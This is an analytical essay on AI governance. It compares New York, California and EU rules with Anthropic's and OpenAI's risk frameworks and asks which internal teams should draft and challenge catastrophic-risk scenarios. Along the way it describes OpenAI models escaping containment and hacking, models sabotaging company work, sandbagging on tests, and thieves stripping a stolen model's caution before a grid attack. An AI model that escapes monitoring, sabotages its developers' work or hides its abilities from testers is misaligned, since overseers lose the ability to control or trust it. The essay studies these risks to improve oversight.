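New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses almost the same words as SB 53 to list what the framework must cover, including internal governance, third parties and internal use.

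New York's law gives the state somewhat more control than California's does. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative to quarterly summaries on internal use. The office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements. Companies must give it the names of three contacts for official inquiries, but they don't have to name anyone responsible for risk assessment. As in California, the legislature dropped a third-party audit requirement from earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

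New York's definition of a catastrophic risk could also affect which scenarios a company writes. The harm threshold is low, at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. But the incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight". If thieves closely direct a stolen model while it attacks the power grid, a company could argue that humans were overseeing it and that the scenario falls outside the definition. The EU Code has no such condition for cyberattacks. A company that chose its scenarios using only New York's law could therefore leave out the grid attack.

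New York's law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and its full duties apply only to companies that have such a model and annual revenue above $500 million. A highly capable model trained with less computing power would not count as a frontier model.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act, signed on July 6, 2026, as the first of the three state laws to require an annual independent audit of compliance. That duty begins in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Two California laws signed in September set criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations and require a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A compliance audit mostly checks the process, the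 last of the seven jobs, rather than the quality of the scenarios.

### Enforcement and guidance

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls. In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, so the embarrassment of a public case may matter more.

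In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised, in the framework it published in May, to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but had published no such tiers for its next three major releases. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did publish evaluations under a separate internal framework. The accusation is not a ruling, and missing tiers don't prove that OpenAI skipped the assessments. But SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of the assessments they conduct under their frameworks, so keeping those assessments internal could still violate the law.

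California's first AI safety law did not cover the 2026 attacks by OpenAI's escaped models. The law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI called for amendments to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Guidance could make the duties more specific. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed company frameworks should be among California's early choices. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' focus on transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of law, but it applies less to assigning responsibilities. A rule that the head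 of research may not also run the risk function, for example, wouldn't go out of date with the next model.

### What a company can still decide

A company that signs the EU Code and operates in all three states still makes most of the important choices. It decides who commissions scenarios, how many to write and whether engineers or risk staff draft them. It can let the head of research accept a risk alone, require the chief risk officer's agreement or reserve the decision for the board. It sets its own thresholds, though the Code requires it to judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. The Code encourages challenge but doesn't specify who should provide it, and neither the Code nor the California and New York laws give a risk function a veto.

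The company also chooses how much of this to put in its published framework. If it promises the risk function ten working days to challenge every scenario before a release, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable. Staff under pressure to finish in three days could then point out that rushing might break the law. A promise of "appropriate internal review" would be much harder to break, so a cautious legal department may prefer it.

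## How the leading AI companies divide the work now

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, company staff write and estimate the scenarios, and top executives decide whether to release a model. The companies differ mainly in who handles the analysis in between. At OpenAI, a committee of leaders reviews it and makes a recommendation, while at Anthropic a designated officer approves it jointly with the chief executive. Neither Anthropic's safety policy nor the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators mentions an executive who monitors risk and doesn't also run research or product, a role included in the EU Code's model arrangement.

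### Anthropic: experts draft and two executives approve

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's threat models (the specific ways its AI models might cause a catastrophe), test results, safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. The policy doesn't specify how detailed a threat model has to be, so one could be a full step-by-step scenario or a single paragraph.

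Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft a report. Other staff criticise it, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases and further development. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

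Sending the criticism to the board is a strength of this procedure. If engineers thought the draft underestimated the chance of the model's weights being stolen, directors can read their objections even if the final report leaves them out. But directors normally see the criticism only after the executives have decided.

The policy is weaker on who must challenge the analysis. It invites staff to comment, but it doesn't make any person or team responsible for finding fault or require the drafters to respond. The same experts write the scenarios and estimate the risk, so nobody has to produce a second estimate. The policy doesn't specify which department these experts belong to. If they work in the research teams, the first line drafts the scenarios, provides the evidence and estimates the risk, and the first independent view has to come from a volunteer.

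A lot therefore depends on the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or release models, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its resources and receives reports of violations. The policy doesn't name the officer or restrict what else they may run. An officer who also led research would be approving scenarios about their own department's work, and would comfortably pass only the test of access. An officer with no other job would be more independent, but still not an independent challenger, because the same person can't both accept a risk and object to it.

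Anthropic has limited this concentration of power in a few ways. Staff can report violations to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, so if an executive softened it, many people who know the evidence could notice. The policy also provides for regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The outside review covers only procedure, so reviewers could confirm that staff had commented on a theft scenario without assessing the scenario's quality.

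An April 2026 revision to the policy let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). It also required the company to brief the trust regularly. These changes help the trust find out whether the executives' analysis is sound, but they don't let it block an ordinary release.

### What Anthropic's schedule leaves out

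Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed in public, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. But the policy sets out staff criticism, joint approval and notice to the board only for Risk Reports. Only the officer's approval, which is one of the officer's general duties, clearly applies to a release between reports. Anthropic may follow the fuller procedure anyway, but the policy doesn't commit it to that.

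Scrutiny can come even later for models that only Anthropic's staff use. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and it reviews the decision to use the model in its next Risk Report. This rule covers risks from models that might sabotage the company's work and models that automate research. A higher risk of theft wouldn't necessarily trigger an analysis, even though thieves can copy an internal model's weights as easily as a released model's.

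The power grid case also shows that a policy can require some scenarios and omit others. The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. For models that can automate AI research, the policy recommends that developers argue that theft of the model would not significantly raise the risk of catastrophic harm. That argument would cover an attack on the grid, but a model might be able to help black out a region long before it can replace Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic handles legal duties in separate documents, so it may write the grid scenario for regulators even though this policy doesn't require it.

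### OpenAI: a committee reviews and executives decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company maintains a threat model for each and sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could significantly increase an existing danger, and one that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of danger. The grid attack fits the cybersecurity category, where the framework mentions hacking of industrial systems as a possible result of Critical ability.

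The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, has a part in most of the seven jobs. Before a release, it works roughly as follows:

1. It has already reviewed and approved the threat model for each category. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a new model, the group decides.
2. Staff run automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper tests, such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour.
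3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the harm could happen, matches safeguards to each, and assesses the remaining risk.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

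Approving threat models separately from test results helps keep teams from weakening their assumptions. If the group has already agreed that a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, a team that later wants to assume a criminal gang instead would have to reopen an approved document, which is harder than choosing a mild assumption in a new one. OpenAI also sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model has crossed a threshold.

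The same group approves the premise, judges the evidence and recommends the decision, so it could miss a mistaken initial assumption at all three stages. Its members are company leaders, and some may run the teams whose work it reviews. The group can consult independent experts but doesn't have to.

Under the framework, the group's requests should also be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible if it prevents a month's delay for a test that nobody needs, but it means the advisers consider disruption before the executives do. If the group thinks the grid scenario justifies six weeks of security work but recommends two, the executives may mistake two weeks for the group's technical judgment and then bargain it down further. It would be better for the group to show them the full request first, with the less disruptive alternative beside it.

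### The argument over what OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a danger a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore applies only to specific dangers OpenAI can name and measure. This matters for scenario analysis because some of the worst scenarios are hard to measure. For example, someone writing a scenario might have a credible account of a model hiding its abilities from testers but no reliable test for it.

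OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that need more study. It includes long-running autonomous action, deliberate underperformance in tests, and undermining safeguards. The company promises to develop threat models for these, and some already trigger extra work. For instance, if a model reaches High in a tracked category and can also act autonomously for long enough, it needs a report on safeguards against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI also has a good reason to demand measurement, because a vague category gives testers nothing to test and makes the result easy for executives to dismiss. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework's changes divided experts, several of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily and pointed to improvements.

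The companies have also borrowed from one another. OpenAI says that its two kinds of report parallel those in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, and that its five criteria draw partly on Meta's framework. A shared format makes companies easier to compare, but borrowing can also spread a gap in one framework to others.

### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

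OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks in its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and doesn't yet estimate the likelihood or severity of that risk. The newer framework also includes smaller disasters, such as incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework still requires hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or thousands of people dead or gravely injured, so a $90 billion blackout with no casualties would qualify only under the newer definition. Staff who write the grid scenario therefore need to know which framework it is for.

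OpenAI's public text gives little detail about who does what. Its section on responsibility takes up less than a page and mostly identifies which legal entity answers for which law. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance with the EU Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions. OpenAI says it develops risk scenarios and estimates probabilities, but the document doesn't identify the staff who do so or mention internal audit.

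The roles may exist even though the document doesn't describe them. For the EU, the document is only a public summary of a fuller framework that goes to the AI Office, which may know much more. But employees and outside critics have to work from the summary, and they would struggle to show that OpenAI had departed from an arrangement it never publicly described.

The framework is clearer about changes to its own text. The Safety Advisory Group and several executives, including the head of preparedness and the chief compliance officer, can propose changes. The legal department runs the process and assesses the framework at least once a year. OpenAI presents important changes to the board's safety committee and the Irish board, and publishes its reasons within 30 days. Lawyers are well placed to check whether the company meets its obligations, but they probably need help from people who understand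 the tests to tell whether a new hacking threshold is too lenient.

### What happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, made one dedicated team, Preparedness, responsible for researching, testing, monitoring and forecasting risks, and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The team also coordinated with colleagues in security and policy. It therefore did much of the drafting, evidence gathering and estimating, and a reader of the framework could tell who was responsible for noticing that a danger had been missed.

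In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper found the company had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly said it was streamlining before selling shares to the public, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

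OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company still has research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's article first appeared without a comment from OpenAI. Constantin later added the denial and noted that the division by subject was not in dispute.

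For scenario analysis, that division matters more than whether the team still exists in name. It could improve individual scenarios, because a cybersecurity lead who works with the people training the model can get a hacking test run quickly and is less likely to misread the result. It could also bring the people drafting scenarios closer to those who want to release the model. How close depends on which teams the leads work in and who sets their pay, which neither account covers.

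The division causes more difficulty when a scenario crosses subjects. In the grid case, the company's security staff know how thieves might copy the weights, and the cybersecurity lead knows what the model could do to a control network. If the thieves then use the model to develop a better version of itself, the self-improvement lead also has to be involved. Each could write an accurate account of one part and assume that someone else will connect the parts. Jain could do that personally or assign it to someone, and may already have done so. The May framework gave a head of preparedness a say in changes to it, but OpenAI's published response mentions only Jain and the research leaders.

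### When competitors are less careful

Both companies let competitors' behaviour affect how much risk they accept. The argument for this is based on marginal risk, which is how much one company's model adds to the danger from everyone else's.

For example, suppose four companies have equally capable models, and thieves who attack any one of them have a 40 percent chance of copying its weights. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one model from the first three companies is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. Adding the fourth raises it to 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 percent. The fourth company can argue that its model adds only 9 percentage points to the danger, even though its own security fails 40 percent of the time. Each of the other three can make the same argument, although thieves would probably get at least one model.

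Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, dropping that promise and separating its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

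This is a reasonable argument about the effects of a pause, and a policy that admits its limits may be more honest than a promise the company would break under pressure. But the new policy weakens the position of anyone inside Anthropic who wants a delay. Under the old promise, they only had to show that the model was too dangerous. Now executives can reply that a delay would make the world no safer, a claim that is much harder to disprove and that suits the company commercially.

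Anthropic's main protection is to involve more people. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the Risk Report. If the company also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report has to describe how competitors compare, how that affected the assessment, and the benefits of continuing. The weak point is who decides what counts as "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so an executive who wants to go ahead may also decide whether the board and trust have to approve. Letting the trust make that judgment would be a small change and would remove the conflict of interest.

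OpenAI instead sets conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protections, conclude that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's, and outsiders could check at least the public announcement. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This could make its ordinary recommendations more lenient without OpenAI formally relaxing anything.

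### How the arrangements have worked so far

There is little public evidence about practice, and it comes mostly from the companies themselves. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several lapses. It said that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. It concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

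The delay seems harmless, and Anthropic used the time to improve the tests. The missing techniques are more worrying, because without them a model looks less capable than it is. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but it also judged for itself that its mistakes didn't matter. One of its remedies was to extend the interval between tests from three months to six. That may well produce better tests, as Anthropic argues, but an outside checker might have asked for more testers instead.

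In May 2025 Anthropic made another revision that directly affects the theft scenario. The security standard for its more dangerous models no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, whereas it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, and stopping a skilled employee who already has access may be unrealistic. But theft by a dishonest employee is one of the most obvious routes in a reverse stress test of the grid case. Even if the standard excludes that route, the scenario has to include it, and someone has to accept the risk explicitly.

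Anthropic has also found it harder to rely on tests alone. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. As judgment replaces clear test scores, it matters more who makes the judgment and who can dispute it.

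The Hugging Face attack is the most informative case at OpenAI. More than a year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had warned in its framework that an autonomous model with strong hacking skills might bypass the sandboxing and monitoring meant to contain it, and that the company could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Yet, by its own account, OpenAI did not act on several warning signs. A more detailed scenario might have helped, for instance by specifying which alerts should stop a test. But the larger failure was that OpenAI did not act on a danger it had already identified, and better drafting alone wouldn't have fixed that.

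OpenAI's defenders have a better example in its next major decision. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the day before. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that type on hold and suspended many research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI took these disruptive steps before it had firm evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold. But they came soon after a public embarrassment, so they don't show what the company would have done without one. OpenAI says the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the attack.

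OpenAI also told reporters in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly set in 2023. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. The same page still linked to the 2025 version and described the safeguards OpenAI required for Astra.

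The company was apparently deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had one to release. By then it had learned a great deal about the danger, which may have led to better safeguards than it could have designed in 2025. But its staff also knew which requirements would delay Astra. If the company had written the standard a year earlier, a challenger could have insisted on it more easily.

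In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They can provide evidence and raise objections, but OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

### Who holds each job

The table draws on Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's two frameworks, and OpenAI's August 2026 description of its safety team. "Not stated" means the main text of the company's policy or framework leaves the point open, though the company may have settled it elsewhere.

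| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The policy sets the schedule and four minimum threats. Not stated: who briefs the drafters | The frameworks set the categories, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. Not stated: who commissions scenarios that cross categories |
| Drafting | Internal subject experts. Not stated: their department | Probably the research leaders for each subject, under the head of safety. Not stated: who combines their work |
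| Supplying technical evidence | Internal testers, with outside tests as appropriate. Not stated: which team is responsible | Internal testers, with outside tests if the company thinks them necessary. Not stated: which team is responsible |
| Estimating | The experts who draft the report | Staff assess the remaining risk, and the Safety Advisory Group judges it. Not stated: who sets the probabilities |
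| Challenging | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders. Not stated: whether drafters must reply | The Safety Advisory Group, with independent experts if it wants them. Not stated: who challenges the group |
| Accepting or refusing the risk | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role. Not stated: what happens if the two executives disagree | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
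| Checking the process | Regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review. Not stated: who does the internal reviews | Legal and compliance reviews, including an annual assessment of the governance framework. Not stated: any role for internal audit |

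## Deciding what research and product teams should write

Anthropic's subject experts draft its Risk Reports, and research leaders probably do similar work at OpenAI. If these people belong to the first line, the teams that build a model also describe how it could cause a catastrophe. That is a conflict of interest, but a company still has good reasons to want them to do it.

### What only the builders know

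In the power grid case, the thieves have to get the stolen model running and train out its caution, a step with an assumed probability of 0.30. Suppose two researchers once tried this on an earlier model, succeeded in an afternoon and never wrote it up because they were working on something else. If that leads them to raise the probability to 0.60, the estimate for the whole scenario doubles, from 0.6 percent to 1.2 percent. A risk function could ask for test results, but it wouldn't know to ask about this experiment.

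Researchers also know how they trained the model and which safeguards they tried and abandoned. Engineers who dropped a monitoring tool because it missed half the attacks in practice runs can guess where its replacement will fail. Product teams know what is planned, such as a version that runs unattended for three days or a copy hosted in a business partner's data centre. Each plan creates a new way to misuse or steal the model, and a risk officer may not hear of it until weeks after it appears in a launch document.

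The other argument for having research and product teams write scenarios is that people are more likely to act on a scenario they have written. An engineer describing how thieves get past the night shift may notice that nobody reads the alerts at weekends, and fix that the same day. If another department writes the scenario, the engineer may treat it as that department's problem.

### Piper Alpha: the operator writes the safety case

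Safety engineers have argued for decades about who should do the writing, mostly over safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a company has its risks under control. The idea spread through the offshore oil industry after July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry.

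Cullen found that nobody had systematically identified and assessed the platform's hazards. In a speech years later, reported by Energy Voice, he said those responsible had relied on emergency shutdown valves and a limited water-spray system, and the first explosion wrecked both. He called this "a dangerously superficial approach". According to the government's summary to Parliament in Hansard (1990), senior managers were also too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of the operator, Occidental. But the inspection system put too little emphasis on how Occidental managed safety.

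*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) explains that before Cullen's proposals, the same rigid regulations applied to every installation. Cullen proposed that each operator instead write its own safety case, identifying its hazards and showing how it would control them. The regulator would review the case continuously. A parliamentary debate in Hansard (1991) describes the regulator's role as probing the operator's assessments, auditing its monitoring and testing the actual results.

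This supports writing scenarios inside the company but doesn't settle which department should write them. Cullen used "operator" to mean all of Occidental, so a safety department at headquarters could have written the safety case. His scheme also relied on a regulator with the power to reject the safety case. The EU Code and the California and New York laws don't require an official to approve a company's scenarios before a release, so an AI company has to rely more on people inside the company to challenge them.

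### Nimrod: a safety case nobody examined

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

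The Ministry of Defence had hired the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to do most of the work on the safety case. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard, and deliberately didn't tell the ministry how many. The ministry's project team gave the task to a relatively junior person, failed to read BAE's reports carefully and later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. None of the three organisations took charge of the fire hazard, and many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

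Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The review recommended bringing this work in-house and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role. It also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind authors to manage danger instead of assuming safety.

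Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, draws the usual lesson that a company has to own its safety case, carry out the measures in it and keep it up to date, rather than buy it from consultants and ignore it.

BAE was a contractor, but it knew the aircraft's design, so its closest counterpart in an AI company is the research team that trained the model. The safety case lacked the knowledge of people who flew and repaired the aircraft. If model trainers write the grid scenario alone, they may repeat part of BAE's mistake. They need help from product staff who see what customers do with the model, security staff who deal with real intrusions, and someone who has worked in a grid control room.

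The Haddon-Cave review recommended that an independent military regulator, rather than the front line, should own the risk case for each type of aircraft. Aircrew also have a reason to be candid that AI researchers lack, because they are on board if the analysis is wrong. Researchers have more to lose than most people from a delayed release, but no more than anyone else in the region from a two-week blackout.

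Cullen's later inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed 31 people, provides the most direct support for the claim that authors act on what they write. In evidence that Haddon-Cave quotes, a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to produce safety cases "completely ineffective". A report for the inquiry argued that employees who help write a case become more committed to it, and senior executives said their employees' contributions had been surprisingly valuable. This evidence is testimony from experienced people, not a comparison of companies, but it supports the same conclusion as the Nimrod case.

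### The London Whale: a unit that measured its own risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In early 2012, its London traders built enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the trades the London Whale. The positions lost about $6.2 billion that year.

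The bank measured the unit's risk by its value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. In January the unit exceeded its limit. At the end of the month, the bank adopted a new model developed by one of the unit's own analysts, and the unit's value at risk fell by about half, according to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses.

The review of the model was weak. According to CFO magazine's summary of the findings of the bank's own task force, a risk committee approved the model, but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations. Its reviewers found that the model ran on spreadsheets and was "error prone". The unit's risk committee met infrequently, and some of its risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the unit's practices. The unit's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the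 traders built their positions.

The bank later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers where the analyst had meant to use their average. Since a sum is twice the average, this made the market look about half as volatile as it was. This could happen without anyone cheating. If the mistake had doubled the reported risk, the unit would have been even further over its limit, and someone would probably have checked the formula within days. But the mistake made the unit appear to be back within its limit, so people had less reason to check.

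The same thing could happen in a test of an AI model. Suppose the research team writes the program that scores its hacking tests, and the program wrongly counts every attempt that runs out of time as a failure, making the model look less dangerous than it is. If the release depends on a low score, nobody on the team has an urgent reason to reread the program, so they may miss an error they have the skill to find.

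JPMorgan's traders and analysts knew the positions better than the risk managers did, and their unit still reported far too little risk. This undermines the argument that the people with the most knowledge should also have the final say on the numbers. But JPMorgan is only one case, and it had a risk function, so letting traders build the model can't explain all the losses.

### Where safety researchers belong

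So far "research and product teams" has covered people with very different incentives, and a company that treats them alike wastes some of its best critics. A product manager may have a launch target, with a bonus and a reputation that depend on meeting it. A safety researcher may have no such target and may have taken the job to prevent catastrophes. That researcher's colleagues would think less of them for playing down a danger.

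But a researcher without a launch target may still not be independent. The head of research may set the safety team's pay, allocate its computing power and decide whether its projects continue. Safety researchers can also overestimate risk, since an alarming result makes their work look more urgent and may bring them more staff. Reviewers should therefore question high estimates as readily as low ones.

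Researchers count as first or second line depending on what they do and whom they report to. Those who train caution into the model or build its filters are managing risk, so they are in the first line, however worried they are about catastrophe. Those who test other people's models and safeguards are doing second-line work. But if they report to the head of research, they lack the independence of a second line, because the person whose release they might delay controls their careers. Some banks call this kind of team "line 1b" because it checks the business from inside.

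A company should therefore count safety researchers in a research division as first line if they built what they are assessing, if someone in research or product sets their pay or budget, or if they can't take a disagreement to someone above the head of research. This fits the EU Code's model arrangement. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's frameworks don't give enough detail to classify either company's safety researchers by these criteria.

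If a company counts its research division's safety team as the second line, it may see no need for anyone else to challenge a scenario before executives decide. Internal audit might notice the mistake, but Schuett observed in 2022 that medium-sized AI research labs usually had no internal audit team. Without one, the safety team would be the only check on the division that employs it.

### Dividing the seven jobs

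Supplying technical evidence is the only job the first line should do alone, because nobody else can run the tests as well or explain an odd result as quickly. But the people who produce the evidence shouldn't choose which parts of it others see. The file should include raw results, abandoned tests and an account of what the team tried that didn't work. The research lead should sign a statement that the file is complete. Someone outside the team should also be able to read the scoring program, because that is where an error like JPMorgan's would go unnoticed.

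Research and product teams should write the steps of a scenario that depend on the model, such as how long it can work unattended or how easily thieves could train out its caution. People who know attackers and power grids should write the other steps. Someone outside research and product should control the final text, because an author with a release date to meet can soften a scenario by leaving out a step. The finished scenario should be short enough for engineers to read and correct. Critics in the offshore industry complain that safety cases there can exceed 800 pages, which makes them hard for anyone but a regulator or a safety specialist to use.

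Research and product teams can start an analysis but shouldn't set its limits. Researchers will often be the first to see that a model has learned something dangerous, and product managers the first to know about a risky integration, so both should have a duty to report it and the right to request a scenario. If they also decide which attackers and outcomes to study, they can choose ones that the safeguards already handle.

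Research and product teams should also contribute estimates, but someone who isn't responsible for the release should set the official estimate. The teams should write down a range for each step, with reasons, before they see anyone else's figures. Suppose the research team puts the chance of a successful theft at 0.20 and a risk analyst puts it at 0.40. The gap shows where to look for more evidence, and they would have missed it if they had started by agreeing on a number.

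Research and product teams can't be the official challengers of their own scenario. They should reply to objections in writing and be free to dispute other people's assumptions, including a risk analyst's belief that the model can do something it can't. Safety researchers from a different project are especially useful critics because they know where tests tend to give misleading results. If they share a boss with the drafters, someone independent should also challenge the scenario.

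The first line should have more power to refuse a risk than to accept it. The head of research should be able to stop or delay a release alone, because that person may see a problem first and has little reason to invent one. Accepting the risk should require that person's signature, so that the executive who runs the work also answers for it, as well as someone else's agreement. Most of the people a blackout would harm have no connection to the company, and an executive with a release target shouldn't be able to accept the danger on their behalf alone.

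The first line's only role in checking the process should be to hand over records and answer questions. For example, a team that gave its challengers two days instead of ten shouldn't be the one to tell the board whether two days was enough.

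## Deciding what a separate risk function should control

If the research and product teams shouldn't have the last word on a scenario or its official estimate, the obvious candidate is the risk function, the second line in the three lines model. But a company can easily create one that is too weak to be effective. Credit Suisse's risk function had its own limits and stress scenarios, and the bank still lost about $5.5 billion on a single client in March 2021.

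### Archegos: a risk function that kept making exceptions

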